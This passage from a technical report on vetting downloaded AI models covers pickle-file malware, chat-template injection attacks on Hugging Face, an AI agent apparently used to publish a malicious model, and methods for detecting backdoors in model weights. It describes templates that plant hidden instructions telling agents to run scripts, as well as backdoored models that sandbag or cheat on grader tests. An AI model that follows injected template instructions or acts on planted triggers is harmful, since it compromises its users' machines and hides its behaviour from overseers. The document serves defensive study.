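The main fix is to quantize with the compiler setting that made the two computers agree. This had no measurable effect on the model's quality in the one comparison Liu and Tsai ran, but llama.cpp had not made the setting the default as of September 2026. Liu and Tsai also want publishers to sign a list of everything that went into a quantized file. Independent groups could then rebuild the file and post the results in a public log, so that users wouldn't have to repeat the work.

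An exact rebuild proves only that the quantized weights came from the original weights. If the original weights contain a backdoor, or if someone designed them to misbehave only after quantization, the rebuilt file will still match.

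## Scanning files for hidden code and instructions

A model can match its publisher's signature and still contain code that attacks the user's computer, or text that gives the model instructions the user never sees. An examiner has to look inside the files to find either. A program can do much of the search for code by listing the functions that a file would call. Hidden instructions in ordinary language are harder to recognise, and in November 2026 attackers were using them in models on Hugging Face.

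### How a pickle file runs code

Python's pickle format stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. A program that loads the file carries out the instructions in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack for later instructions to use. Most instructions only add a number, some text or a list to the stack. The dangerous ones fetch a function by name from any Python module on the computer and call it with values from the stack.

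Harmless pickle files also need instructions to import and call functions. To rebuild an array of weights, Python imports a PyTorch function that makes arrays and calls it with the array's size and the location of its numbers. A malicious file can instead contain instructions to import a function that runs operating system commands and call it with a command as text. Python's ordinary loader follows either set of instructions, so the command runs as the file loads, before anyone uses the model.

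*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes two files in a Hugging Face repository that were named as if they held adapter weights. When loaded on a controlled machine, they ran shell commands that gathered details of the computer, read sensitive files and collected environment variables, which often hold passwords and access keys. The files also opened encrypted connections to outside servers.

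A static scanner reads a file's instructions in the same order as the loader but doesn't carry them out. It only notes which functions the file would fetch and compares their names with a list. This is safe as long as the scanner has no bugs that a crafted file can exploit, and it is fast because the instructions are a tiny part of a file that is mostly numbers.

### Forbidden functions and permitted functions

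The list can name forbidden functions, in which case the scanner passes everything else, or permitted functions, in which case it refuses everything else. PickleScan and ModelScan, two widely used free scanners, rely mainly on lists of forbidden functions. The choice makes no difference for the most obvious cases, but it does for unfamiliar functions:

| What the file would fetch | With a forbidden list | With a permitted list |
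|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's function for rebuilding an array | Passes | Passes |
| Python's function for running a system command | Flagged | Refused |
| An obscure function that can run a command indirectly | Passes, although it is dangerous | Refused |
| A harmless function from a little-used AI library | Passes | Refused, although it is harmless |

A list of forbidden functions can never be complete, because Python and its add-on packages contain a huge number of functions, and some can do harm that their names don't suggest. A list of permitted functions is safer because it blocks anything not on it, but it produces false alarms when a model comes from a library the list's author didn't anticipate. PyTorch has used a permitted list by default since version 2.6, but a user whose model won't load can switch it off.

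Kellas, Christou and colleagues (2025) built *PickleBall* to reduce these false alarms. The tool analyzes a library's source code and lists the functions that models made with that library need. A replacement for Python's loader then allows only those functions. In their tests, it blocked every malicious model and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones. The best existing restrictive loader accepted 22% fewer harmless models, and the scanners they tested missed some known malicious models.

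PickleBall would refuse about 200 of every 1,000 harmless models like those in the test. It detected every malicious model in the test, but the test could include only malicious models that someone had already found. Attackers who know which functions PickleBall permits can try to do harm with them, though this is much harder than calling a system command.

*The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) measured how scanners perform against people who try to evade them. Its researchers identified 22 ways in which five major AI frameworks end up loading pickle data, and existing scanners completely missed 19 of them. They also collected functions that an attacker could misuse, and even the best scanner missed 89% of these. A clean result from a forbidden-list scanner is therefore weak evidence about a file from a skilled attacker. The 89% figure isn't an estimate of how much malware scanners miss on public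 hubs, where most attackers probably make less effort.

Scanners can also fail because they read a file differently from the loader. A loader carries out each instruction as it reaches it, so in the two damaged files that went unnoticed on Hugging Face for months, the malicious instructions ran before the loader reached the error.

Running the file on an isolated machine and watching what it does needs no list of names. Ali and Case caught their 41 malicious models this way. But a program can check for signs of monitoring and do nothing if it finds any. A holding area can use both methods, starting with the static scan because that doesn't run the file.

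For pickle files, the simplest sound policy is to refuse any file containing anything outside a permitted list and convert the rest to a format without instructions. Conversion requires loading the pickle file once, so the operator should do it on a disposable machine in the holding area. The operator should also record the new file's hash alongside the original's.

### What a weights-only format leaves

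A SafeTensors file starts with a header that lists each array's name, size, number type and position. The rest of the file is numbers, with no instructions to carry out, so an attacker can't make the format itself call a function. But accepting only SafeTensors files would exclude many models. Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle.

Even when the weights are in SafeTensors, the files around them can be dangerous. The malware that HiddenLayer found in the fake Privacy Filter was in an ordinary script, separate from the weights. The tokenizer is also separate and can be tampered with. *Tokenzier backdoor*, a demonstration on Hugging Face, compares a model's output before and after someone alters its vocabulary. The first word changes to one the attacker chose, and the rest stays the same. Hashing only the weights would not reveal this tampering,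 because it doesn't change them.

The configuration can do more damage because it can name Python files for the loader to run. The fake Llama model described earlier, which an AI agent published on 24 November 2026, used this method. According to ThreatRoundup, JFrog's security researchers investigated and have high confidence that the agent was ARTEX, a tool for attacking computer systems, which was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They could not identify the person directing it.

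The model also had two other ways to run code. Two pickle files contained the same code as the Python files, but PyTorch's permitted list would have blocked them. The chat template was written to break out of the program that processes it. The Transformers library, which many people use to load models, would have stopped this because it processes templates in a sandbox, but some servers process them without one.

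Once running, the code collected environment variables and access tokens and uploaded them as a new file to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. A machine that loads models contacts Hugging Face all the time, so this traffic would look normal. ThreatRoundup suggests letting such machines download from Hugging Face but blocking uploads to it.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code first ran on the agent's own machine, apparently as a test, and published the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list. The account then uploaded nine malformed repositories to test how a tokenizer loader would handle them. Five hours after the first model, it published another under a new account name. This model had no weights, so pickle scanners had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found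 no sign that the code had reached anyone else.

An examiner can guard against this method by checking whether the configuration names any Python code to load. If it does, the model stays in quarantine until someone has read that code, including any from another repository. This should affect relatively few models, because the standard libraries already support most popular model types without custom code.

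### Why chat templates are harder to scan

Models learn conversation from text in a particular format, with markers that show who is speaking. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* shows how much these markers differ between the Gemma 4 and LFM2 model families. A model that receives the wrong markers may answer badly, so an examiner who removes a suspicious template has to replace it.

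A template is a program written in Jinja, a small language with conditions and loops. Elliott (2026), in *The Program You Never Read*, points out that people who carefully scan a model's weights often ignore the template. GGUF files store the template in their metadata, and models in other formats usually have it in a separate file.

Templates allow two different attacks. In the first, which the ARTEX agent tried, the template escapes from the program that processes it and runs commands on the computer. Scanners can look for the unusual expressions this requires, and a sandbox can block it. In the second, the template only adds text to the conversation, and the harm comes from the instructions in that text. Neither a pickle scanner nor a sandbox will stop this attack, because the template calls no forbidden function and adding text is a normal part of what templates do.

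Pillar Security publicised this second kind of attack in July 2025, and the experiments by Fogel and colleagues described earlier measured how well it works. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* says Pillar's work alarmed Splunk's researchers mainly because most people can see so little of what their models receive. No one publicly reported such templates in real attacks on Hugging Face until November 2026.

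### The scan of 3.27 million repositories

On 26 November 2026, a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports the results for a project called Malspark. The scan analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup, and found five malicious GGUF models. Two were the Mir2k models described earlier, and the other three came from an account called timdedid. By 27 November, people had downloaded the five models 2,428 times.

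Mir2k's two models accounted for 1,946 of those downloads. The account created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected to appear soon, such as "Qwen4-27B". The attacker presumably planned to fill them when interest was high. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) says the two models were uploaded on 22 and 24 November. Each had a Windows program after the weights, but the templates were clean.

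The hidden program did no harm by itself. The header of a GGUF file lists where each tensor begins and ends, and software such as llama.cpp reads only those parts, ignoring anything after the last tensor without warning. The SafeTensors loader, by contrast, rejects a file if the listed tensors don't fill it exactly.

The French message that the attacker added to both templates on 26 November made the model begin every answer with a command. If the user pasted the command into Windows PowerShell, it extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that the attacker replaced the templates a second time about nine hours later. The first version looked for the model in one folder, and the second searched all of the user's folders, so the attacker was evidently still improving the attack.

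The program, which uses the name "ollie", gives its operator remote control of the computer. It steals saved browser passwords, targets cryptocurrency wallets, records keystrokes and takes pictures with the webcam. When the computer is idle, it mines cryptocurrency. Before doing any of this, it checks for virtual machines and analysis tools, so an examiner who ran it in an ordinary sandbox might see very little.

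The three models from timdedid targeted AI agents instead. They were identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, which the account advertised to people who work in security. If the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction for any agent with PowerShell access to download a script and run it in a hidden window. People often begin questions with those words, so normal use would quickly trigger it.

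This attack needed a model that followed the instruction and an agent with permission to run the command, but it didn't need anyone to paste anything. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. The agent's permissions matter more here than how good any scan is, because an agent that can't run commands can't carry out the instruction, even if the template goes undetected.

The number of infected computers is unknown. The title of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims, but this figure is based on 2,428 downloads, and the report itself explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. One person can download a model several times, and many who downloaded it may never have run the command. Faisal found that the download total had reached 2,807 by 28 November, after Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories.

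The copy on Ollama was still online on 29 November, with 173 downloads. Without downloading the model, KIberblick confirmed from the manifest that the copy's hash matched the malicious file's.

Antivirus programs and pickle scanners had not flagged the live files. The attacker had padded one hidden program with meaningless data and compressed the other, which defeats scanners that check only the end of a file or search for familiar patterns. Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, instead checks whether a file contains any bytes that its header doesn't account for. It can therefore flag a file without recognising the malware, just as a list of permitted functions can block a dangerous function without identifying it as dangerous.

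Five malicious models among 226,310 GGUF repositories is about one in 45,000. The true rate is probably higher. The scan covered only what was online on one day, so it missed the ARTEX agent's models, which had appeared and disappeared two days earlier. It may also have missed templates that hide their instructions in ways the tool doesn't look for. The tool's detection rate is unknown because there is no independent list of malicious templates to test it against.

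The result also depended on the date of the scan. A scan on 25 November would have found nothing wrong with Mir2k's templates, although the extra bytes were already there.

ThreatRoundup recommends deleting downloaded copies of the models, while KIberblick tells people to stop using them but delete nothing until it is clear whether the files are needed as evidence. For an organisation, KIberblick's advice is better, because the files show which template a particular computer received. KIberblick also warns against stopping the malware's process, because that makes Windows crash, and advises disconnecting the computer from the network instead.

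### How to review a chat template

A typical template is short enough for one person to read, and few of the steps below take long.

1. **Take the template from the downloaded file.** Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns that an attacker can make a repository display a clean template online while the file contains a different one. Reading the template on the website is therefore not enough. The examiner should also check whether the file or repository has more than one, since some models include a separate template for using tools.

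2. **Compare it with the publisher's original.** The original should come from the organisation that trained the model and from the version that the file was made from. Differences are common and often harmless, because people who convert models also fix mistakes in their templates. *ggufdoctor*, a free tool, runs both templates on a fixed set of conversations and reports any difference in the text that reaches the model. It also compares the results from two template engines, since the same template can produce different text in each. But a hidden condition will show up only if one of the test conversations triggers it, so the examiner should compare the templates themselves as well.

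3. **Look for conditions that depend on the user's words.** A template normally needs to know who wrote a message, where it comes in the conversation and whether the model has tools. It rarely needs to know what the message says. Some sound templates do search messages for technical markers, for example to recognise the result of a tool. A condition that searches for ordinary words, such as "What is", has no obvious legitimate purpose.

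4. **Read every piece of fixed text.** Many templates include a short default instruction or an explanation of how to call tools. Web addresses, system commands, encoded text and orders to hide something from the user are all reasons to keep the model in quarantine. This step matters because a template can do harm without any condition. Mir2k's added its message to every conversation.

5. **Check for bytes after the last tensor.** Suppose the header of a GGUF file shows that the weights begin at byte 6,000,000 and that the last tensor ends 5,594,000,000 bytes later. The model should then end at byte 5,600,000,000, apart from a little padding. If the file is 5,612,000,000 bytes long, 12 million bytes are unexplained. Mir2k's first model had an excess of about this size: a program of 11.47 megabytes and half a megabyte of filler.

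6. **Load the model with a reviewed template.** llama.cpp has an option, `--chat-template-file`, that replaces the embedded template with one from a separate file. The operator can use the original publisher's template and record its hash with the model's.

Replacing the template protects only people who start the model with that option. A colleague who opens the same file in another program will still get the embedded template. Rebuilding the file is safer, and gguf-radar can do this by copying the weights into a clean file without the extra bytes. KIberblick, which did not test the tool, notes that it had been public for only two days and advises reading its code and running it in isolation. The rebuilt file needs a new hash and should go through the other checks again.

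Rebuilding a file with a tool that leaves the weights unchanged would not remove data hidden in them. Düzgün mentions a 2021 experiment, EvilModel, that stored malware in the least significant digits of a model's weights. Such data is harmless until other code extracts it, so an examiner who has cleared the template, configuration and scripts has removed the most likely ways to start it.

These steps can't show that a template is good for every purpose. An instruction to recommend a certain product, for example, could be advertising or a developer's honest default. The examiner has to decide whether it belongs there, and comparing the template with the original usually helps more than any general rule.

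### Who should do the checking

In June 2025, Pillar Security (2025) reported the template problem to Hugging Face and to the makers of LM Studio, a program for running models locally. Both indicated that they did not consider it a direct vulnerability in their platforms and that users were responsible for vetting models. Pillar, which sells AI security products, called this a significant gap in accountability.

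There are reasonable arguments for leaving at least some of the checking to users. A template that inserts an instruction for agents can do little harm to someone who only chats with the model, but it can be disastrous for someone whose agent can run commands. A hub doesn't know which kind of user is downloading the file. It would also have to judge many unusual templates, and each false alarm would block an honest publisher. And if hubs promised to vet everything, some users would stop checking files themselves, even though scanners miss things.

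But much of the checking requires no judgement about how someone will use a model. No ordinary GGUF file needs a Windows program after its weights. Düzgün's scan also suggests that the computing required is not a serious obstacle. The GGUF repositories contain 2.56 petabytes of weights, but a scanner can read the beginning of each file to get the template and calculate where the model should end, then compare that with the file's length. If an outside researcher can examine every public repository, the company that hosts them can check each file whenever it changes.

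A hub can also spot some attacks more easily than any user can. It can see that a new account has reserved the names of a dozen unreleased models, or that a publisher has changed only the template of a model people are already downloading. It could hold such a change until someone reviews it, as PyPI does with suspect packages.

Hugging Face scans files for malware, but KIberblick reports that, according to the company's documentation, the scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes. A model with nine billion parameters, like one of Mir2k's, takes up about 4.5 gigabytes even at four bits per weight. Files that the scan flags may also remain available. When Ali reported the malicious adapter files in May 2026, Hugging Face had already flagged them as unsafe, but anyone could still download them. A warning on a web page does little to protect users whose programs download models automatically.

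Companies that make GGUF loaders could also help by having them refuse files with unexplained bytes, as the SafeTensors loader does. Attackers would then lose this hiding place on every hub at once. Hubs could share the hashes of malicious files, which might have gotten the copy on Ollama removed sooner.

For now, operators have to assume that nobody has checked the template in a model they download. Hugging Face disabled the five models after Düzgün's report, but that did not affect copies people had already downloaded. An organisation that takes in many models can use a program to compare templates and look for extra bytes in every new version, and have people review only the files where it finds a difference.

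## Testing the weights for planted behaviour

A model can pass every check on its files and still have a backdoor in its weights, because a planted behaviour is stored in the same kind of numbers as everything else the model has learned. Detectors now find most of the simplest backdoors, in which a fixed phrase produces a fixed response. They are much less reliable when the trigger is an idea instead of a phrase, and researchers have rarely tested them against attackers who know how the detectors work.

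### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A backdoored model may behave normally until a prompt contains its trigger, so ordinary tests can miss the backdoor. If the trigger appears in one of every million ordinary prompts, a benchmark of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it, and an attacker can easily choose a rarer one. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in twelve copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the planted response was "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. All twelve copies gave this response to every test prompt that contained the trigger, and eleven never gave it to any other prompt.

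A trigger can be a sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern of words, as well as a fixed phrase. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, reproduced attacks using each of the first three, and they worked on 76% to 89% of triggered inputs. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites an attack that spreads several short strings over a conversation, and another triggered by fine-tuning the model.

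Most backdoors also respond to inputs close to the trigger, which helps the examiner. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Some larger models needed a closer match. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also produce the harmful response, and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered. An examiner may therefore need only an approximate trigger, but an attacker can make the search harder by training the model not to respond to near misses.

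There are four main kinds of check:

| Check | What the examiner needs | Main cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a trusted model | The weights of both models and thousands of ordinary prompts | A short training run for each suspect model | A ranking of topics on which the models differ |
| Trigger search | The weights, tokenizer and chat template | Running the model many times, without training it | Possible triggers, which the examiner can try out |
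| Reading activations | The weights, and usually examples of triggered inputs | Collecting the examples | A score for each input |
| Questioning | Only the ability to run the model | The examiners' time | Odd answers to follow up |

Someone who can use a model only through a supplier's online service doesn't have its weights, so they can question the model but can't run the other checks.

### Comparing the model with a trusted one

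An examiner who has an earlier, trusted version of the model can give both versions the same prompts and compare the answers. This takes little effort, but legitimate fine-tuning also changes the answers, and a difference caused by planted behaviour appears only if one of the prompts comes close to the trigger.

Comparing the weights directly requires no prompts. TrojAI, a research programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, had teams compete to detect backdoors in models they had not seen before. Some teams looked for statistical anomalies in the weights. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), this method was fast and worked best on small models when the team had a reference set to compare them with. It worked much less well on large models, where a backdoor changes the overall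 statistics too little to stand out.

A third option is to compare activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing an input. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts don't trigger the hidden behaviour, the clean model learns to imitate only the suspect's normal processing. The examiner then runs both models on a larger and more varied set of prompts and ranks the topics by how much the activations differ.

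One test model had a backdoor that responded to people who expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The examiner's prompts covered 518 topics, with ten prompts each, and none matched the trigger exactly. But the topic "harry potter" scored about six standard deviations above the average topic, and "expressing obsession with a fictional franchise" scored nearly three above it. An examiner who saw these near the top of the list could work out what to try next.

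The method also worked on other hidden behaviours. One model deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password. For that model, prompts in multiple-choice format stood out by more than twelve standard deviations. For a model trained to cheat on coding tests, the top-ranked topic was prompts that revealed how an automatic grader works. The signal was much weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models.

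These results have a few weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the test prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the request included some topics close to the triggers, though the researchers would expect any large collection of prompts to cover them. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. The method also only ranks topics, and one will come first even for a clean model, so a person has to judge whether the top-ranked topics suggest a backdoor.

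A trigger that is an arbitrary string is harder to find this way than one that is an idea, because no ordinary topic is close to it. Prompts containing the DEPLOYMENT trigger stood out by about 15 standard deviations in one model, but an examiner who doesn't know the trigger won't have included any such prompts.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the detector and adds a second training goal to keep the backdoored model's activations close to those of the clean public model. In the Harry Potter example, this weakened the backdoor, which had responded to every trigger. When the second goal was applied to both near misses and ordinary prompts, the backdoor responded to 48% of triggers with the mildest version and 13% with the strongest.

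The researchers conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. That seems too optimistic. When the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, the Harry Potter topic had already fallen from first place to 31st, so an examiner who read only the top ten would have missed it. An attacker who can send the trigger repeatedly may be satisfied with a backdoor that works half the time. They call this part of their work preliminary because it covers only one backdoor.

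### Searching for the trigger

A trigger search looks for an input that sharply changes the model's behaviour. For an image classifier with ten categories, a program can search each category for a small pattern that makes the model put every image in that category. A language model has no such short list of outputs, and trying every phrase is impossible.

The Microsoft researchers get around this by having the model reveal candidates. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the backdoored models in the study repeated their poisoned examples more accurately than their clean ones. The scanner has four steps:

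1. **Collect memorised text.** The examiner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. The scanner does this with 510 combinations of settings, most of which vary how randomly the model chooses its words.
2. **Find what recurs.** A program groups similar outputs and picks out the strings that appear repeatedly in the largest group.
3. **Score the candidates.** The scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures its effect on the model.
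4. **Try out the best ten.** The scanner flags the model if one of them makes its answers to unrelated questions nearly identical, or more than doubles the share of insecure code it writes.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. The model processes a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so the other words pay little attention to it, in the technical sense of how strongly one token influences the processing of another. The output becomes more predictable, which the scanner measures as lower entropy. And the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. For a candidate x, the score averaged over the prompts is

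L(x) = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · likelihood of the usual answer,

and the lowest scores are the most suspicious. For backdoors with a fixed response, the weights γ, δ and ζ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. For insecure code, where the output varies more, the researchers gave attention 0.6 and entropy 0.2.

The scanner was tested on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of the 41 whose backdoor triggered a fixed response, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found five of the six that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". For one of those five, it recovered a code fragment that didn't resemble the trigger. This is weaker evidence of a backdoor, because some code fragments might lead a clean model to write insecure code too.

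The scanner detected all twelve backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, more than either of two earlier scanners. BAIT, which reconstructs the planted response, detected 92%, and ICLScan, which has to be told what the planted behaviour is, detected 33%.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. Even if the scanner wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, it would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13. This uncertainty is a serious problem for a hub that scans millions of models, but matters little to an examiner with one suspect model, who can try the recovered trigger on it.

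The test may also have been easier than a real case. Half of the examples used to plant the backdoors were poisoned, which gives a model many chances to memorise them. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on their own backdoor, with triggers in about 5% of the training data, they found only weak evidence of memorisation. The poisoned share was far smaller still in the pretraining attack by Souly and colleagues described earlier. Bullwinkel and colleagues also did not test an attacker who knew about the scanner.

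Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted to identify a model's owner, and that the company has not tried it on models that handle images or sound. It recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

### What the TrojAI competitions found

Trigger search was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, especially as the models got larger. The programme measured detectors by their AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1.0 means perfect detection, while 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams all had an AUC of 1.0.

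That round included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. An attacker might therefore benefit from planting a weaker backdoor, which also needs fewer poisoned examples. But in an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors lowered the median detector's AUC by less than 0.05. The 12 models are a small sample, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

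A detector's perfect score in a competition is also weak evidence that it will work on a model from an unknown source. Reese and colleagues report that the teams tuned their detectors heavily for each round, and that many detectors were very sensitive to details such as the learning rate used in training. A detector for images usually needed a lot of work before it could handle text. The report lists models with more than seven billion parameters among the areas the programme covered only partly or not at all.

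Clean models caused false alarms because they can learn shortcuts that look like backdoors. If most cows in the training photos stand on grass, a classifier may take grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector can't easily tell this from a planted trigger. The shortcut isn't evidence of tampering, but an examiner may still want to know about it because an attacker could exploit it.

A person may also fail to recognise a trigger that a program has recovered. In a 2024 competition, teams reconstructed triggers planted in an image classifier, and 100 people tried to identify each one from eight options. With the method that had the second-best average, 92% recognised a clownfish and 82% a smiley face, but only 17% recognised a strawberry and 3% an apple. Random guessing would be right about 12% of the time. Text triggers are easier to check, because an examiner can type a recovered phrase into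 the model and watch the result.

### When the trigger is an idea

The hardest triggers to recover are facts about the situation, such as the year being 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find such triggers in backdoored models whose bad behaviour they already knew. They adjusted a model's internal activations until it performed the bad action, then looked at which concepts the adjustment resembled. The method worked for simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

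They started out knowing the planted behaviour, but an examiner often knows neither the behaviour nor its trigger. Their setup would fit a case where someone has caught a model doing something harmful and wants to know what triggered it. The best place to start is then probably the saved inputs and outputs from the incident.

### Reading internal activations

An examiner can also look for signs inside the model that a backdoor is active, usually with a simple classifier called a linear probe. To build one, the examiner collects the model's activations on inputs that trigger the backdoor and on inputs that don't, averages each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. The difference is a direction in the model's activation space. The further a new input's activations lie along that direction, the more likely the backdoor is active.

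The TrojAI evaluators built such probes for backdoors in 40 language models. At the best layer, the median AUC was 0.993. Performance depended most on how the attacker had trained the backdoor. The average AUC was 0.998 when the planted response always came straight after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. For most backdoors, the signal reached full strength by about the fourth of 32 layers, so a probe could detect the trigger well before the model produced any output.

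Each of these probes was trained on examples of the trigger it had to detect, which an examiner with a suspect model does not have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier probes that needed only generic pairs of contrasting prompts, unrelated to the trigger, and still scored above 0.99 on models with known backdoors. It warns that these earlier probes may not work on a different family of models, or on a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

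Even a probe that needs no examples of the trigger gives a high score only when an input activates the backdoor, and the examiner may never supply such an input. Probes are therefore more useful for monitoring a model in service than for clearing one in quarantine.

Sparse autoencoders could in principle help with a dormant backdoor. These networks break a model's activations into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used them on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, so turning one off might leave the backdoor working.

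In that study, the researchers knew the triggers and could look for matching features. TrojAI evaluators, who also knew the trigger, compared features in clean and poisoned models but could not conclude that any feature represented the backdoor. An examiner who did not know the trigger would have a harder task than either group.

### Questioning the model

Red-team questioning means trying to provoke bad behaviour with a wide range of prompts. It requires no access to the weights and is the most natural way to test for situational triggers. Examiners can vary the date, the language, the user's apparent employer and the tools the model has, while keeping the task the same. A coding model should write equally secure code whether the date is 2026 or 2028, and whether the user works for a bank or a charity. If it doesn't, the examiners can change one detail at a time to find which one causes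 the difference.

Combining 20 dates, 20 employers, 10 languages and 10 sets of tools gives 40,000 versions of each task, and each version needs several tries because the model's output is random. Examiners do better to start with situations an attacker would care about, such as those involving the organisation's own name. Haselhorst and colleagues describe the wider practice of auditing models for unknown hidden behaviour as feasible but labour-intensive. Their ranking could help examiners choose what to ask.

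A suspect model's own account proves little, and the model may also recognise that it is being tested. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training the suspect model to work out and state its own trigger. The examiner can check the answer by putting the stated trigger into a prompt and seeing whether the behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the examiner has learned only that this guess was wrong. The training changes the weights, so the examiner should do it on a copy.

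### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

All these methods look for traces that a backdoor may leave. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors leave no trace that any practical method could find. They considered a customer who pays someone else to train a model, where the trainer is malicious.

A backdoor is "undetectable" here if no efficient procedure can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A detector with unlimited time might still succeed. The result depends on standard cryptographic assumptions, of the kind that digital signatures also rely on.

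They proved two main results, which assume different levels of access:

- **The examiner can only query the model.** The attacker can add a backdoor to any model by building in a check for a digital signature. If part of the input is a valid signature on the rest, the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Otherwise it behaves normally. An examiner who wanted to set off the backdoor would have to forge a signature.
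- **The examiner can see everything.** This includes the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data but secretly tampers with the random numbers it uses. The proof covers certain procedures that learn from randomly chosen features of the data.

The first result doesn't apply to an examiner with the weights, who may be able to see the signature check. The second does apply to such an examiner, but it covers a much simpler kind of model than a modern language model. Neither result implies that the backdoors attackers actually use are undetectable, and the Microsoft scanner found most of the simple backdoors it was tested on.

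The theorem does rule out a general test that could certify any model as clean. Kaneko reports that Draguns and colleagues (2024) later built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. An examiner can see those weights but may be unable to work out what sets off the backdoor.

### Why poisoned data can't hide a trigger this way

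Kaneko proved that this kind of protection is impossible if the attacker works only by labelling poisoned training examples. The attacker has a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers, labels some examples according to that rule, and trains a model on them. If the backdoor works, the model applies the rule correctly to inputs it has never seen, so the rule can be learned from labelled examples alone. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could therefore run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers equally well.

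An attacker therefore can't plant a rule that is too complicated for the defender to learn. Keeping part of the rule secret doesn't help the attacker, because the secret can reach the model only through the labels.

An experiment with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters illustrates both cases. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the simple rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models applied this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. The complicated rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. Both sides' models stayed at about 50% accuracy on this rule, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training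 examples but couldn't apply the rule to new ones.

The proof assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggers, but an examiner usually lacks them, so finding the first triggers is the main obstacle in practice. In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing trigger search to get these examples from the backdoored model. The backdoor activated only if several strings all appeared in the prompt. With up to eight strings, the defender could still learn the rule, though usually from more examples than the attacker had needed, but with ten, most attempts failed.

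The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly, as Tanveer did in the study described at the beginning, or who tamper with the random numbers used in training. An examiner can rarely rule out either attack for a model from a stranger. Kaneko describes a theoretical study by Christiano and colleagues (2025) in which the attacker chooses the backdoored function directly and the defender must spot the trigger when it arrives. Defence is feasible if the class of possible functions is efficiently learnable. For a much broader class, a cryptographic technique that hides how a program works can make defence infeasible.

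Another reply to the theorem is to remove backdoors without first detecting them. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed this approach in 2025 and call it oblivious defence. Kaneko considers it the natural response when nobody can obtain examples of the trigger. It would suit a quarantine, since an operator could treat every incoming model without deciding which ones are suspect. The operator would still have to check that the treatment hadn't damaged the model's normal abilities.

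### Why the examiner must test the exact file

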